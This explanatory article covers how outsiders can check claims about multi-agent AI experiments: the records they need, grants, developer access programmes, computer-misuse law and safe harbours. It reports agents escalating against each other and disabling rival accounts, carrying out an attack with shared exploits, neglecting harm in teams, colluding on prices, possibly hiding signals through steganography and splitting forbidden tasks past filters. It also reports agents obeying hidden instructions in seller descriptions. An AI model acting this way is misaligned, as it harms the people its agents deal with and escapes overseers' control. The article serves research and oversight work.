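# Independent research and outside scrutiny of multi-agent AI experiments

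## What a multi-agent experiment is and what checking one requires

A multi-agent experiment is a study or test run in which several AI agents affect one another, whether or not the designers intended it. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a message channel. AI companies run these experiments to see how their models behave in groups, and academic researchers run them to study markets, teamwork and conflict. When a company reports what its agents did, outsiders often have only its report to judge by. Outside scrutiny means checking such a claim against the evidence, either by rerunning the experiment or by examining the company's methods and records.

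The need to check multi-agent experiments has grown with the use of agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the possibility that agents will come to deal with one another more often than people do. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents carried out an attack using exploits that other agents had shared on a message board, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

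### Agents, harnesses, transcripts and principals

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent through a harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes each agent in its harness by five attributes: the model, the role assigned by its standing instructions, the tools it can use, the other agents it can contact, and the tasks it starts with. Changing any of these may change how the group behaves, even if the model stays the same. The agents cannot read each other's reasoning. They communicate only through messages and files in a shared folder, so an experimenter can record everything that passes between them.

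The transcript is the record of one agent's run. Anthropic's engineers include the agent's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results in it. They distinguish it from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. In their example, a flight-booking agent's transcript ends by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. An outsider checking a claim about agents needs both the transcript and the outcome, because text about an action is weak evidence that the action took place.

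A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The agents in an experiment may share one principal or have different ones. When a single organisation runs a team of agents, such as a managing agent and several programming agents on a software project, the agents share a goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the typical failure in this case miscoordination, meaning that the agents do not achieve the goal they share. When agents have different principals, as when a shopper's agent bargains with a seller's, their goals overlap only in part. The group can then fail through conflict, which leaves the parties worse off than they needed to be, or through collusion, which is unwanted cooperation at somebody else's expense.

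According to Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, most present-day cases are teams of agents under one principal. These are easier to check because one organisation holds every transcript. When agents with different owners interact in the open, each owner holds only part of the record, and perhaps nobody holds all of it. Experimenters avoid this problem by playing all the owners themselves. The trade-press article *When AI Agents Clash* describes an Anthropic test in which researchers gave three Claude agents incompatible instructions for the same software project and did not tell them about each other. The agents treated the interference as deliberate obstruction and escalated, even disabling rival accounts.

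### Why tests of single models do not settle the matter

Agents that behave well individually can still fail as a group. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. The trained pair failed in 31 of 40, although each model had learned a workable rule. The experiment used models of the GPT-3.5 generation and created the conflict deliberately, so it is evidence that such failures are possible, but not that they are common.

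Newer work has found the same gap in teams that share a goal and a model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 consulting and software tasks. On average, the teams did better on the business goal but followed the developer's specified behaviour less closely. Single agents refuse more often, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score, so Shen and colleagues removed the refusals to see whether the gap remained. For Claude Opus 4.1, the gap on a seven-point ethics scale shrank by about a fifth, from 2.92 points to 2.27.

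Srinivasan and colleagues looked for the cause. One of their tasks was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch 95 per cent of the cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000, but no program could do both. Catching that many cases among the 100 test patients meant treating at least 27 people, which raised the average to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to sacrifice. In tests with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team of one manager and eight programmers than for a single agent. The programmers tended to stay within their assigned modules, and they often did not test the finished program for harm or fix the harm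 they saw. Testing one agent could not have exposed this behaviour, because a single agent has no teammates to leave the problem to.

The gap varies by model and task. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was about one point on the same task, and Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap there, had the smallest on another task. This irregularity is the main difficulty in forecasting a team's behaviour from its members. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore concludes that developers should assemble the agents as they will deploy them and test the system over many rounds. Most safety evaluations still examine models in isolation, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), which announces a funding call for work on the problem.

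### Five things an outsider needs

A claim about a group of agents therefore has to stand on evidence about the group. To check it, an outsider needs:

- the exact version of the model;
- the environment code, meaning the program that simulates the market, office or network in which the agents act;
- the prompts and settings of every agent;
- the complete logs, including the messages between agents;
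- the number of runs, including those that the experimenters discarded.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) lists slightly different requirements for a single agent: the environment version, the task specification, the agent's configuration, the parameters that control how the model picks its words, and the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of chance events. According to the paper, anyone with this information can reproduce the run. When several agents run at the same time, however, messages can arrive in a different order on the second attempt even if every setting is identical, and one late message may change what the group does. Outsiders therefore can't expect to repeat a run exactly, but they can compare one large set of runs with another, which is why the logs and the number of runs matter so much.

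Researchers can supply nearly all of this. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), a study of how agents use material from subordinate agents, comes with its harness, model versions, settings, prompts, code and the results of each episode. Its reproducibility statement does not list a count of discarded runs, which would take almost no effort to publish and which readers cannot work out for themselves.

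### An invented case: fifty agents that fix prices

Suppose a developer reports that 50 trading agents, each selling for a different firm in a simulated market, began to fix prices. Earlier research makes the claim conceivable. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two competing agents set prices to maximise long-run profit, and both quickly settled above the competitive price, the one at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone. But Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that the effect depended on the number of sellers: prices were 22 per cent above the competitive level with two patient sellers, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and only 3 per cent with five. Price-fixing among 50 would therefore be a surprise, and an outsider should ask what else could have produced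 the report.

If the developer updated the model halfway through an experiment, a rise in prices may date from the switch to the new version. A model that is bad at pricing could also charge too much without colluding. An outsider who knows the exact version can check for this by testing one agent alone. Keppo and colleagues ran such a test and confirmed that a lone agent came within 5 per cent of the most profitable price. They used an open-weight model, one whose files anybody can download, so that others could repeat the work. Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment on a version of GPT-4 identified by its date and later found similar results with GPT-5.2.

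The environment code would show whether prices were high. In the simple two-seller market that Keppo and colleagues analyse, each seller's sales are *a* − *b* × (own price) + *d* × (rival's price), every unit costs *c* to supply, and the competitive price is (*a* + *bc*) / (2*b* − *d*). If *a* = 10, *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and *d* = 1, the competitive price is 4, which is four times the cost without any collusion. If *d* is 1.5 instead, so that a seller gains more sales when its rival raises its price, the competitive price is 4.8. A price of 4.8 is therefore 20 per cent above the competitive price in the first market but equal to it in the second, and a reader who has only the price cannot tell which market the agents were in. The code would also show whether all 50 sellers competed with each other. If the program had sorted them into 25 separate pairs, the result would no longer be surprising.

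The agents' instructions may also explain a result. Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that differed in a few lines. One repeated the instruction to protect profit, while the other added that a seller who undercuts its competitor typically sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were markedly higher with the first. The time horizon matters too. When Keppo and colleagues told both agents to care only about immediate profit, the price rise disappeared. An outsider who has the prompts and settings can check whether the developer asked for the result, perhaps without noticing.

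The word "fix" suggests an agreement, and the outsider needs the logs to check for one. With them, the outsider could see whether the agents proposed a common price to each other, arrived at it separately, or all 50 passed on the same rise in costs. Excerpts are not enough, because they can mislead. Fish and colleagues broke their agents' written plans into 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war, about one in 370. A developer who quoted a dozen of them could give the impression that the agents wrote about price wars constantly. Nor could an outsider use a handful of quotations to test whether such sentences had any effect. To do that, the researchers reset past runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and found that substantially higher prices followed.

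A result can also be due to luck. If a market drifts into high prices by chance in one run out of 20, a developer who makes 20 runs has a 64 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and could report that run alone. Outsiders can detect this if they know how many runs were made, including discarded ones. The 50 agents in a single run also don't count as 50 independent observations, because they react to each other. Fish and colleagues made 21 runs with each prompt and used one firm from each run to test the difference in prices.

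### Four kinds of outside work

Outsiders can do several different jobs with this material, and a good answer to one question is easily mistaken for an answer to another.

| Kind of work | The question it answers | In the price-fixing case |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Does the result come back when somebody else runs the experiment? | An outsider runs the 50 agents again and measures the prices |
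| Methodology review | Does the way the developer did the study support its conclusion? | A reviewer checks the competitive benchmark and the treatment of discarded runs |
| Incident investigation | What happened on this occasion, and why? | Investigators trace which agent first proposed a common price and what the staff knew |
| Audit | Are the developer's claims true, and do its practices meet a stated standard? | Auditors check whether the company followed its own rule for halting such a test |

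Different kinds of checks can lead to different conclusions about the same experiment. If the developer had miscalculated the competitive price, a replication that reused its code would succeed, but a methodology review would still invalidate the claim. An investigation may explain a single event to the minute without establishing how often such events occur.

"Audit" is the loosest of these words in ordinary use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading AI developer as involving both verification and evaluation, based on deep access to non-public information. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that operates it. By that definition, an outsider who tests a public product and publishes the scores has done an evaluation,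 not an audit.

### Four senses of independence

Readers will want to know whether whoever did the work was independent, which can mean four things. Reviewers' financial independence depends on who pays them, and their independence in choosing the question depends on who decides what to examine and by what criteria. Access is independent to the extent that the developer cannot select what the reviewer sees or cut the reviewer off. Publication is independent if the reviewer decides what appears and when. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant non-public access through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

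Suppose an economist on a university salary investigates the price-fixing claim. She chooses her own question and can publish what she likes, but the developer sends her only 40 transcripts that it selected. She is independent in funding, question and publication, but not in access. The developer also hires a consultant, who can read every log on its servers but must submit his text for approval. He could discover that the developer had discarded 19 of every 20 runs, and the public might never hear of it. If they published opposite conclusions, readers would need to consider which kind of independence the disputed point depended on, rather than who was more independent overall. For discarded runs, a researcher needs both the access to find them and the freedom to report them.

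Actual studies are similarly mixed. Fish and colleagues had support from Anthropic and from research programmes of OpenAI and Google, yet they chose their own question and published a result that is awkward for anyone selling pricing agents. Most of the researchers in Shen's group worked at Anthropic, and their main experiments tested Anthropic's models, so the group was hardly financially independent. But they released their prompts, code and graders, so an outsider who distrusts them can run the same tasks for as long as Anthropic keeps those model versions available.

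## Grants, model access and legal protection for outside researchers

To run an agent experiment, an outside researcher needs money, access to a model, and some assurance that the developer will not close her account or sue her. Money is the easiest of these to get without a company contract.

### The 2026 call for multi-agent safety research

In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, announced up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supports the call for proposals. Researchers had until 8 August to apply for grants in two tiers, up to $300,000 or between $300,000 and $1 million, for projects lasting one or two years. The funders said they would announce the awards in autumn 2026 but do not appear to have done so by early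 October.

The call is about agents that belong to different principals and meet on shared networks. Schmidt Sciences, which manages the call, divides the research into four areas. The first is sandboxes and testbeds, which are reusable environments where researchers can run and compare agent experiments.

Another area is the science of agent networks, which studies how a group's behaviour depends on its members and on which of them can contact each other. The funders want to know when a group can do something dangerous that no member can do alone. For example, agents might split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, and a safety filter that checks one agent at a time would let every piece through. Researchers could also look for sudden changes in behaviour as the number of agents grows.

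Work on agent infrastructure covers the technical systems that let agents identify themselves, build reputations and make commitments. The funders prefer to test and strengthen the systems companies already use, because they think replacing an entrenched protocol would be harder. They also warn against borrowing human institutions without adapting them. For example, a human trader is usually stuck with a bad reputation, but the owner of a badly behaved agent can copy it under a new name.

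The remaining area, oversight and control, covers ways to detect collusion, trace a failure to the agent that started it, and slow or stop an unstable network. These methods have to work when the overseer can see only part of the traffic.

Schmidt Sciences puts testbeds first because it is hard to judge progress in the other areas without them. Suppose two teams each invent a way to detect price-fixing, and each tries it in a simulated market of its own. One detector catches 90 per cent of the cases and the other 60 per cent, but the first team's market may simply have contained more obvious cases. Nobody can tell which detector is better until both teams use the same market. Existing work relies heavily on simple games and simulated social settings, which the funders consider useful but limited. They want testbeds to be:

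- scalable, with a realistic number of agents and a suitable variety of tools and knowledge;
- high-fidelity, so that they capture how leading AI agents behave and not a rough abstraction of it;
- externally valid, meaning that researchers can say under which real conditions to trust the results and under which to distrust them;
- safe and secure, so that researchers can study dangerous group behaviour without letting it out;
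- reproducible, so that researchers can compare methods.

Achieving both scale and fidelity is difficult because the most capable models are expensive to run in large numbers. The funders suggest using smaller models trained to imitate the larger ones. These imitations are useful here only if they fail in the same way as the originals, which is far from certain. On the sepsis task, a researcher using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a cheap substitute for Mythos Preview would have missed nearly the whole gap between teams and single agents.

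External validity is harder still for outsiders to establish. To show that a simulated market resembles a real one, they need records of what agents do in real markets, and the companies that run the agents have those records. The funders welcome proposals that use data from real deployments to design and check testbeds, but their published terms include no offer to supply that data.

### What grantees receive

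The awards consist of money, which grantees may spend on staff, doctoral students, software engineering, conferences, cloud computing and other things, according to the terms that Schmidt Sciences published with its partners. The terms guarantee neither access to unreleased models nor credits for using public ones, although one of the funders develops some of the world's leading models. The funder of a project may add conditions to the final award, so a grantee could perhaps negotiate for more, but applicants had to plan to pay the public price for using models.

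Universities, research institutes and other nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply. Independent researchers could too, but to receive the money they had to join an eligible nonprofit or find one to manage the award. Companies could take part as partners but not lead. Partnering with a company may be the most practical way to obtain deployment data, though the company can still choose what to share. Schmidt Sciences usually funds large projects one year at a time and bases later funding on progress. It typically claims no ownership of the results.

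The call is better suited to new research than to checking what a company has already reported. It excludes solutions that depend on one organisation controlling all the agents, but each team of agents that Shen's and Srinivasan's groups tested worked for a single principal. It also excludes "toy systems", such as repeated games and simple auctions, unless the researchers have a credible way to extend the results to agents with tools and lasting memory. A proposal to rerun the invented market of 50 price-fixing sellers might well fail for that reason. The funders would be more likely to pay for a realistic marketplace in which researchers could later test many claims of this kind.

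Other funds partly fill the gap in computing. A separate Schmidt Sciences call on risks from advanced AI, listed by Granted AI, offers computing resources, software engineering support and credits with leading model providers. The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, typically gives a project between £50,000 and £1 million and may add computing and expert guidance, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI says that the money it has committed does not influence which projects are chosen. The fund made its first awards in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries, and planned a second round for the summer, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund covers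 all research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, so projects on groups of agents must compete with other alignment projects for its grants.

Smaller sums are available for work on multi-agent systems in particular. The AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to a group of 11 grantees, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and one of the projects is about overseeing networks of agents. For doctoral students, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* provides a combined $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, but does not cover tuition or living costs. Applications are open until 20 December 2026.

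### The developers' access programmes

Researchers without a grant can apply to OpenAI and Anthropic for free credits to use their APIs, the interfaces through which a program sends requests to a model. Agent experiments need API access because the software running them has to call the model thousands of times without a person typing. The terms below come from OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* and Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026).

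| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | Up to $1,000, valid for 12 months | $1,000, more in rare cases |
| Who can apply | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation, and nonprofits that do research | Researchers on AI safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority |
| Review | Every three months | First Monday of each month |
| Models | Any publicly available model | The standard public models |
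| Usage rules | Apply in full | Apply in full |
| After a refusal | Applicants receive an email | No reply and no reasons |

The offers are similar, but Anthropic's timetable is better for a researcher in a hurry. Someone who applies to OpenAI at the start of April must wait for the June review and then another four to six weeks, so the credits may not arrive until August. However, Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and does not reply to those it turns down. Both companies also sell API access to anyone in a supported country, so researchers who are refused can still pay full price to use the models.

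The discount covers little of the cost of a multi-agent experiment. If 50 sellers set prices for 300 rounds, one run takes 15,000 requests. If the model reads 3,000 tokens (fragments of words) and writes 300 in each request, it reads 45 million tokens and writes 4.5 million per run. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, a run costs $135 plus $67.50, or $202.50, so the $1,000 would pay for four runs. Fish and colleagues made 21 runs with each of two prompts, and matching that number would cost about $8,500.

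Four runs may also be too few to find what she is looking for. If the market drifts into high prices in one run out of 20, she has an 81 per cent chance (0.95⁴) of never seeing it in four runs. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, she would need 59 runs, costing almost $12,000. That is a small part of a $300,000 grant but far more than either company usually gives. Outsiders with only credits can therefore show that a striking behaviour is possible if they happen to see it, but they can do little to refute a claim that it happens occasionally.

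Both companies also run programmes for scientists, which are easy to confuse with their safety programmes. OpenAI's *Free frontier model access for 100,000 researchers* announces free use of its leading models, starting with 10,000 people, to speed up work in science, mathematics and engineering. Anthropic gives API credits for scientific research in academia and nonprofits, again for standard models and under the ordinary usage rules. These programmes support research that uses the models as tools, so researchers who want to test the models themselves need the safety programmes.

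### Rate limits and changing models

Even a well-funded researcher depends on how the developer runs its service. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, lists obstacles to outside assessment, including the developer's discretion over access, limits on the rate of requests, and models that change during a test. A rate limit mostly just slows an experiment on a single agent, but it can change the result of an experiment on a group. Fifty agents that each send a request every three seconds make 1,000 requests a minute. If the account allows 500, half the requests have to wait, and in a market experiment the agents whose requests go through first may set the price that the others respond to. OpenAI lets researchers ask for a higher limit. A researcher who can't get one could make the agents take turns, as long as she reports it.

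Researchers can reduce the risk of a model changing during a test by requesting a dated version, where the developer offers one. They still depend on the company to keep that version running. Anthropic grants access to certain retired models in special cases, through a separate application and at the standard price. Outsiders may need this access to replicate an experiment, because they may read about it only after its model has been retired.

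Access terms change quickly. Mozilla's 2024 mapping of outside access to closed AI models is now mostly out of date on OpenAI's programme, which OpenAI reopened with changes in February 2025. Both companies have kept the most important restriction, which is that their credits apply only to public models. Researchers therefore cannot use them to examine a model that the developer has tested internally but not released. Anthropic gives access to such models to a very small number of testing partners, whose work under contract is a different kind of scrutiny.

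### Access levels and the claims they support

Researchers commonly describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. An outsider with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the full chain of thought, and white-box access includes the model's internals, such as the numerical weights learned in training. *Expanding External Access* (2026) uses this distinction to propose three access levels. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information about the model, AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information. The time available for a test is another aspect of access.

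The proposal covers tests for dangerous capabilities and is meant to give developers, evaluators and policymakers a common vocabulary. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so a shared scale would at least make disagreements about it more precise. The levels need some adjustment for groups of agents, because seeing into a model is different from seeing what a group did.

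An outside researcher with only black-box access to a model can still learn a good deal by running the experiment herself. She writes the harness, so she controls every instruction and can record every message. She can measure how often a group of public models fixes prices under stated conditions. She can also test some causes, as Fish and colleagues did when they rewrote their agents' plans, which required control over only the model's input. She cannot use this access to establish how an unreleased model behaves, or what happened in an experiment on the developer's own servers.

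Grey-box access would let her check claims about what the agents were planning. The sellers might have sent no suspicious messages but written in their private reasoning that they expected the others to keep prices high. That would be good evidence that the prices were not an accident, although a chain of thought is not a complete record of what drives a model's choices. A version of the model without its safety filters would help her find out why a group of agents refuses to collude. The model itself may be declining, or a separate filter may be blocking the request. A user of the public service often can't tell which, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to know what would happen if the filter failed.

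Researchers need white-box access to support claims about mechanisms inside a model. For example, two agents might coordinate through steganography, hiding signals in small choices of wording that look innocent to a reader. An outside researcher could look for statistical traces of this in the messages alone, but she would have to study the model's internal activity to learn how it encodes the signal. With white-box access, she could also retrain the model to see how little training it takes to make collusion more common. Open-weight models give this access to anyone with enough computing power, which makes them attractive for basic research on agent groups. However, findings about an open-weight model may not hold for a closed one, and the closed model's developer can always raise that objection.

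None of these levels guarantees access to the records of the whole group. If three firms' agents raised their prices together, an investigator with the complete weights of the first firm's model might still not know whether its agent proposed the rise or followed the others. She could answer that question better with the logs of all three firms, even without access to any model's internals. A useful description of access to a multi-agent system therefore has to state whose logs an outsider can read as well as how much of each model she can inspect.

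### Why developers limit access

Developers have reasons for these limits, some better than others. Each additional person with white-box access adds a risk that the model's weights will be stolen or leaked, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Complete logs from real deployments may contain customers' private messages and business secrets. When agents deal with one another, the logs also contain the words of people who never signed up with the developer. A fraudster could also pose as a researcher, which is partly why OpenAI checks applicants and their institutions.

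These concerns are strongest for weights, unfiltered models and customer data, and weaker for the logs of a simulated market in which every buyer and seller is a program. *Expanding External Access* acknowledges that deeper access carries security risks but argues that technical measures, and safeguards already used in other industries, can probably contain them. For example, an outside researcher might run her analysis on the developer's premises and take away only the results. The Schmidt Sciences call also invites work on ways to look for collusion while keeping the underlying messages private, and on zero-knowledge techniques, which let one party prove a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. If such methods matured, a company could prove that its report covered every run without publishing the transcripts.

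Other limits have little to do with security. Anthropic says it set the terms of its credit programme partly to keep a free service with many applicants sustainable. That is a fair reason to cap credits at $1,000 and send decisions by form letter, but a larger budget would remove much of the need for either.

### Account bans and computer-misuse law

Safety testing can look like misuse. A researcher testing whether one agent can corrupt another has to write the malicious message herself, and if she is studying how readily seller agents collude, she may tell some of them to try. A developer who sees only the prompts cannot easily distinguish her from someone planning actual misuse.

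Neither company's programme solves this problem. OpenAI holds researchers to its usage policies, though those who believe they were suspended by mistake can appeal. Anthropic takes action when the share of an organisation's prompts that break its rules reaches a set threshold, and it does not exempt credit holders. It also recommends that a research programme with many members share one account, so a single team studying malicious agents could cause all the others to lose access. A researcher banned halfway through an experiment may be unable to finish it and may have too few completed runs to publish.

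Anthropic offers researchers two ways around its usual enforcement. Those who already work closely with one of its employees can ask that person to seek an internal exemption for them, but this doesn't help critics who have no contacts there. Those who study jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules, can apply to a bounty programme that rewards such findings. The programme is a poor fit for much multi-agent research, because agents may settle on high prices or neglect a shared task without anyone bypassing a safeguard.

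The law also deters outside researchers. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer system without authorisation and allows private parties to sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a system that are closed to them, but not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. The ruling makes it harder to treat every breach of a company's terms as a crime. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. But the policy does not stop a company from suing, and a study of whether agents collude may not count as security research. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also prohibits unauthorised access, and Parliament passed it without a specific defence for good-faith researchers.

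An academic who tests a public model with her own account has to consider the risk of a lawsuit before she starts, usually without a lawyer. A lawsuit may be unlikely, but defending even a weak claim could cost more than her research budget. Nobody can count the experiments that researchers abandoned because of this risk, so the size of the effect is hard to know.

### How a safe harbour works

A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test its system in good faith and within stated rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued for one in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. They said that the companies' terms and enforcement discouraged legitimate safety research, and that access programmes were no substitute because they were underfunded, reached too few people and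 lacked independence from the companies. The present cap of $1,000 suggests the complaint about funding still holds.

Longpre and colleagues' proposal had a legal and a technical part. In the legal part, a company would commit not to take legal action against good-faith research that followed its disclosure rules. This would not help researchers whose accounts the company had closed, so the technical part would protect them from suspension. Because a criminal could claim to be a researcher, the proposal suggested that companies could either let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, decide who qualifies or give suspended researchers a transparent appeal. Letting outside bodies decide would also remove the conflict of interest in a company choosing its own critics.

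OpenAI's appeal procedure resembles part of the technical safe harbour, but it begins after the ban, and OpenAI judges the appeal itself. Anthropic's exemption can protect a researcher in advance, but only if the company approves. Neither company's researcher access programme is a safe harbour in the 2024 proposal's sense. Promises not to sue are more familiar in software security, where many firms publish rules for reporting vulnerabilities. A researcher who relies on such a promise needs to check that it covers a model's behaviour as well as faults such as a leaked password, and that it protects her from losing her account as well as from being sued.

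In 2025 Longpre and colleagues extended the idea to the whole process of reporting a flaw in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They recommended that researchers use standardised reports and follow shared rules of engagement, and that developers open broad disclosure programmes protected by safe harbours. They also called for better infrastructure to pass reports on to everyone a flaw may affect, since the same weakness often appears in several companies' models.

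This last recommendation matters particularly for groups of agents. Suppose a researcher finds that a certain message makes one company's purchasing agent pay too much, and that the agent then forwards the message to agents built on two other companies' models. She would have to notify all three developers and the marketplace operator, and each might think the fault was someone else's. If only one of them had promised not to sue, the others could still sue her over the report. A common reporting channel would let her report the problem before working out who was responsible.

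A model's developer can promise not to sue a researcher, but it cannot authorise her agents to enter computers that belong to somebody else. If she runs a group of agents on real shopping sites and one of them gets into a retailer's customer database, the retailer still has its own legal rights. She would need permission from every site her agents might reach, which is hard to arrange when the experiment is meant to find out where they go. The practical alternative is to build copies of the sites in a closed environment, where she can give the permission herself. She then has to show that agents behave in the copies as they would on the real sites.

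## Experiments that outside researchers run themselves

Outside researchers can study groups of agents without a developer's permission if they use public models and open code. Some run controlled experiments, in which they build the environment, give every agent its task and change one condition at a time. Others work in live settings, where agents use real email accounts or post on a public website and the researchers control little of what happens. Controlled experiments make it easier to find causes, but live settings are more likely to expose failures that nobody thought to test for.

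### Shopping agents in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which one agent shops for each customer and another sells for each business. Nearly all of the researchers worked at Microsoft. They were outsiders when testing Anthropic, Google and Qwen models, but less so when testing OpenAI's, because Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI.

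Each customer wants between one and three items and one or two amenities, such as a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent can search for businesses, question them and pay. The business's agent has access to the menu, prices and amenities, and can answer questions and make offers. The researchers ran the market with 33 customers and 99 businesses, and again with 100 customers and 300 businesses. They used two trades, Mexican restaurants and contractors. Because they generated all the data, they knew the best purchase for every customer.

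They scored each purchase as

utility = (value × fit) − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. They set the value at twice the average price of the items the customer wants. If those items cost $15 on average, a meal that meets every requirement and costs $14 scores 30 − 14 = 16. A $12 meal at a restaurant without outdoor seating scores −12. Adding up the scores of all the customers gives consumer welfare, the main measure in the study. The doubling is a choice. If the value were only 1.2 times the average price, the good purchase would score 4 and the bad one would still score −12, so mistakes would count for much more. Anyone who objects to the choice can change the number in the code and run the market again.

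Bansal and colleagues compared six conditions. Four were benchmarks without any conversation between agents:

- a random business with the right menu;
- the cheapest business with the right menu;
- a random business with the right menu and amenities;
- the cheapest business with the right menu and amenities, which is the best possible result.

In the other two conditions, agents did the shopping, either writing their own search queries and receiving results in pages of ten, or starting with the three businesses that best matched the request. When agents wrote their own queries, the leading commercial models did better than the two benchmarks that ignored amenities. When they started with the best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. This suggests that most of the welfare these two models lost was lost in finding suitable businesses, and little in questioning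 them or choosing between them.

Longer lists of search results made the agents' purchases worse. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of results from three to 100, welfare fell by 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. The researchers suspect that their own design contributed to the decline, so the figures may not apply to other markets.

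The most striking result was that every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and rarely choosing the third. The paper's abstract puts the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, but this is too high for at least one model. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5. If agents behaved this way in a real market, a business could gain more by answering quickly than by improving its service or cutting its prices.

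The researchers also let some businesses put false claims or hidden instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open-weight models to send all their payments to the dishonest business. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### A contest in cooperation

Concordia is an open-source simulator in which agents describe in words what they are trying to do. Another program, called the game master, decides what happens and tells each agent what it can observe. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe a contest that used Concordia at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation sponsored the contest, and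 DeepMind employed several of the organisers, but outside teams built the competing agents. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted an agent.

Every agent ran on the same model, Gemma 2, in a version with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the software around it, such as its memory and the way it processed what it observed. A team with more money therefore could not win by using a better model, and any difference in scores came from the harness. The agents faced five kinds of situation in which cooperation pays but each party also has its own interests:

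- friends choose a pub;
- merchants haggle over prices;
- workers decide whether to strike;
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders;
- contestants on a reality show play a series of games.

The organisers tested each agent in two modes. In resident mode, copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group, which showed whether their cooperation survived a few uncooperative members. In visitor mode, the agent joined a group that mostly followed another strategy, which showed whether it could adapt to the group's customs. The teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then ranked the agents on 14 that the teams had not seen.

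The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents clearly outperformed a simple baseline agent. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The same three agents ranked highest under every method the organisers tried.

Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in practice runs. Smith and colleagues think the teams may have fitted their agents too closely to the public scenarios. A developer that tests a group of agents only in an environment it built could make the same mistake without noticing. The model also sometimes failed to produce meaningful text, which may have lowered the scores. The contest is therefore weak evidence about how well today's leading models cooperate, but its method of withholding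 test scenarios would work with any model.

### What a replication can test

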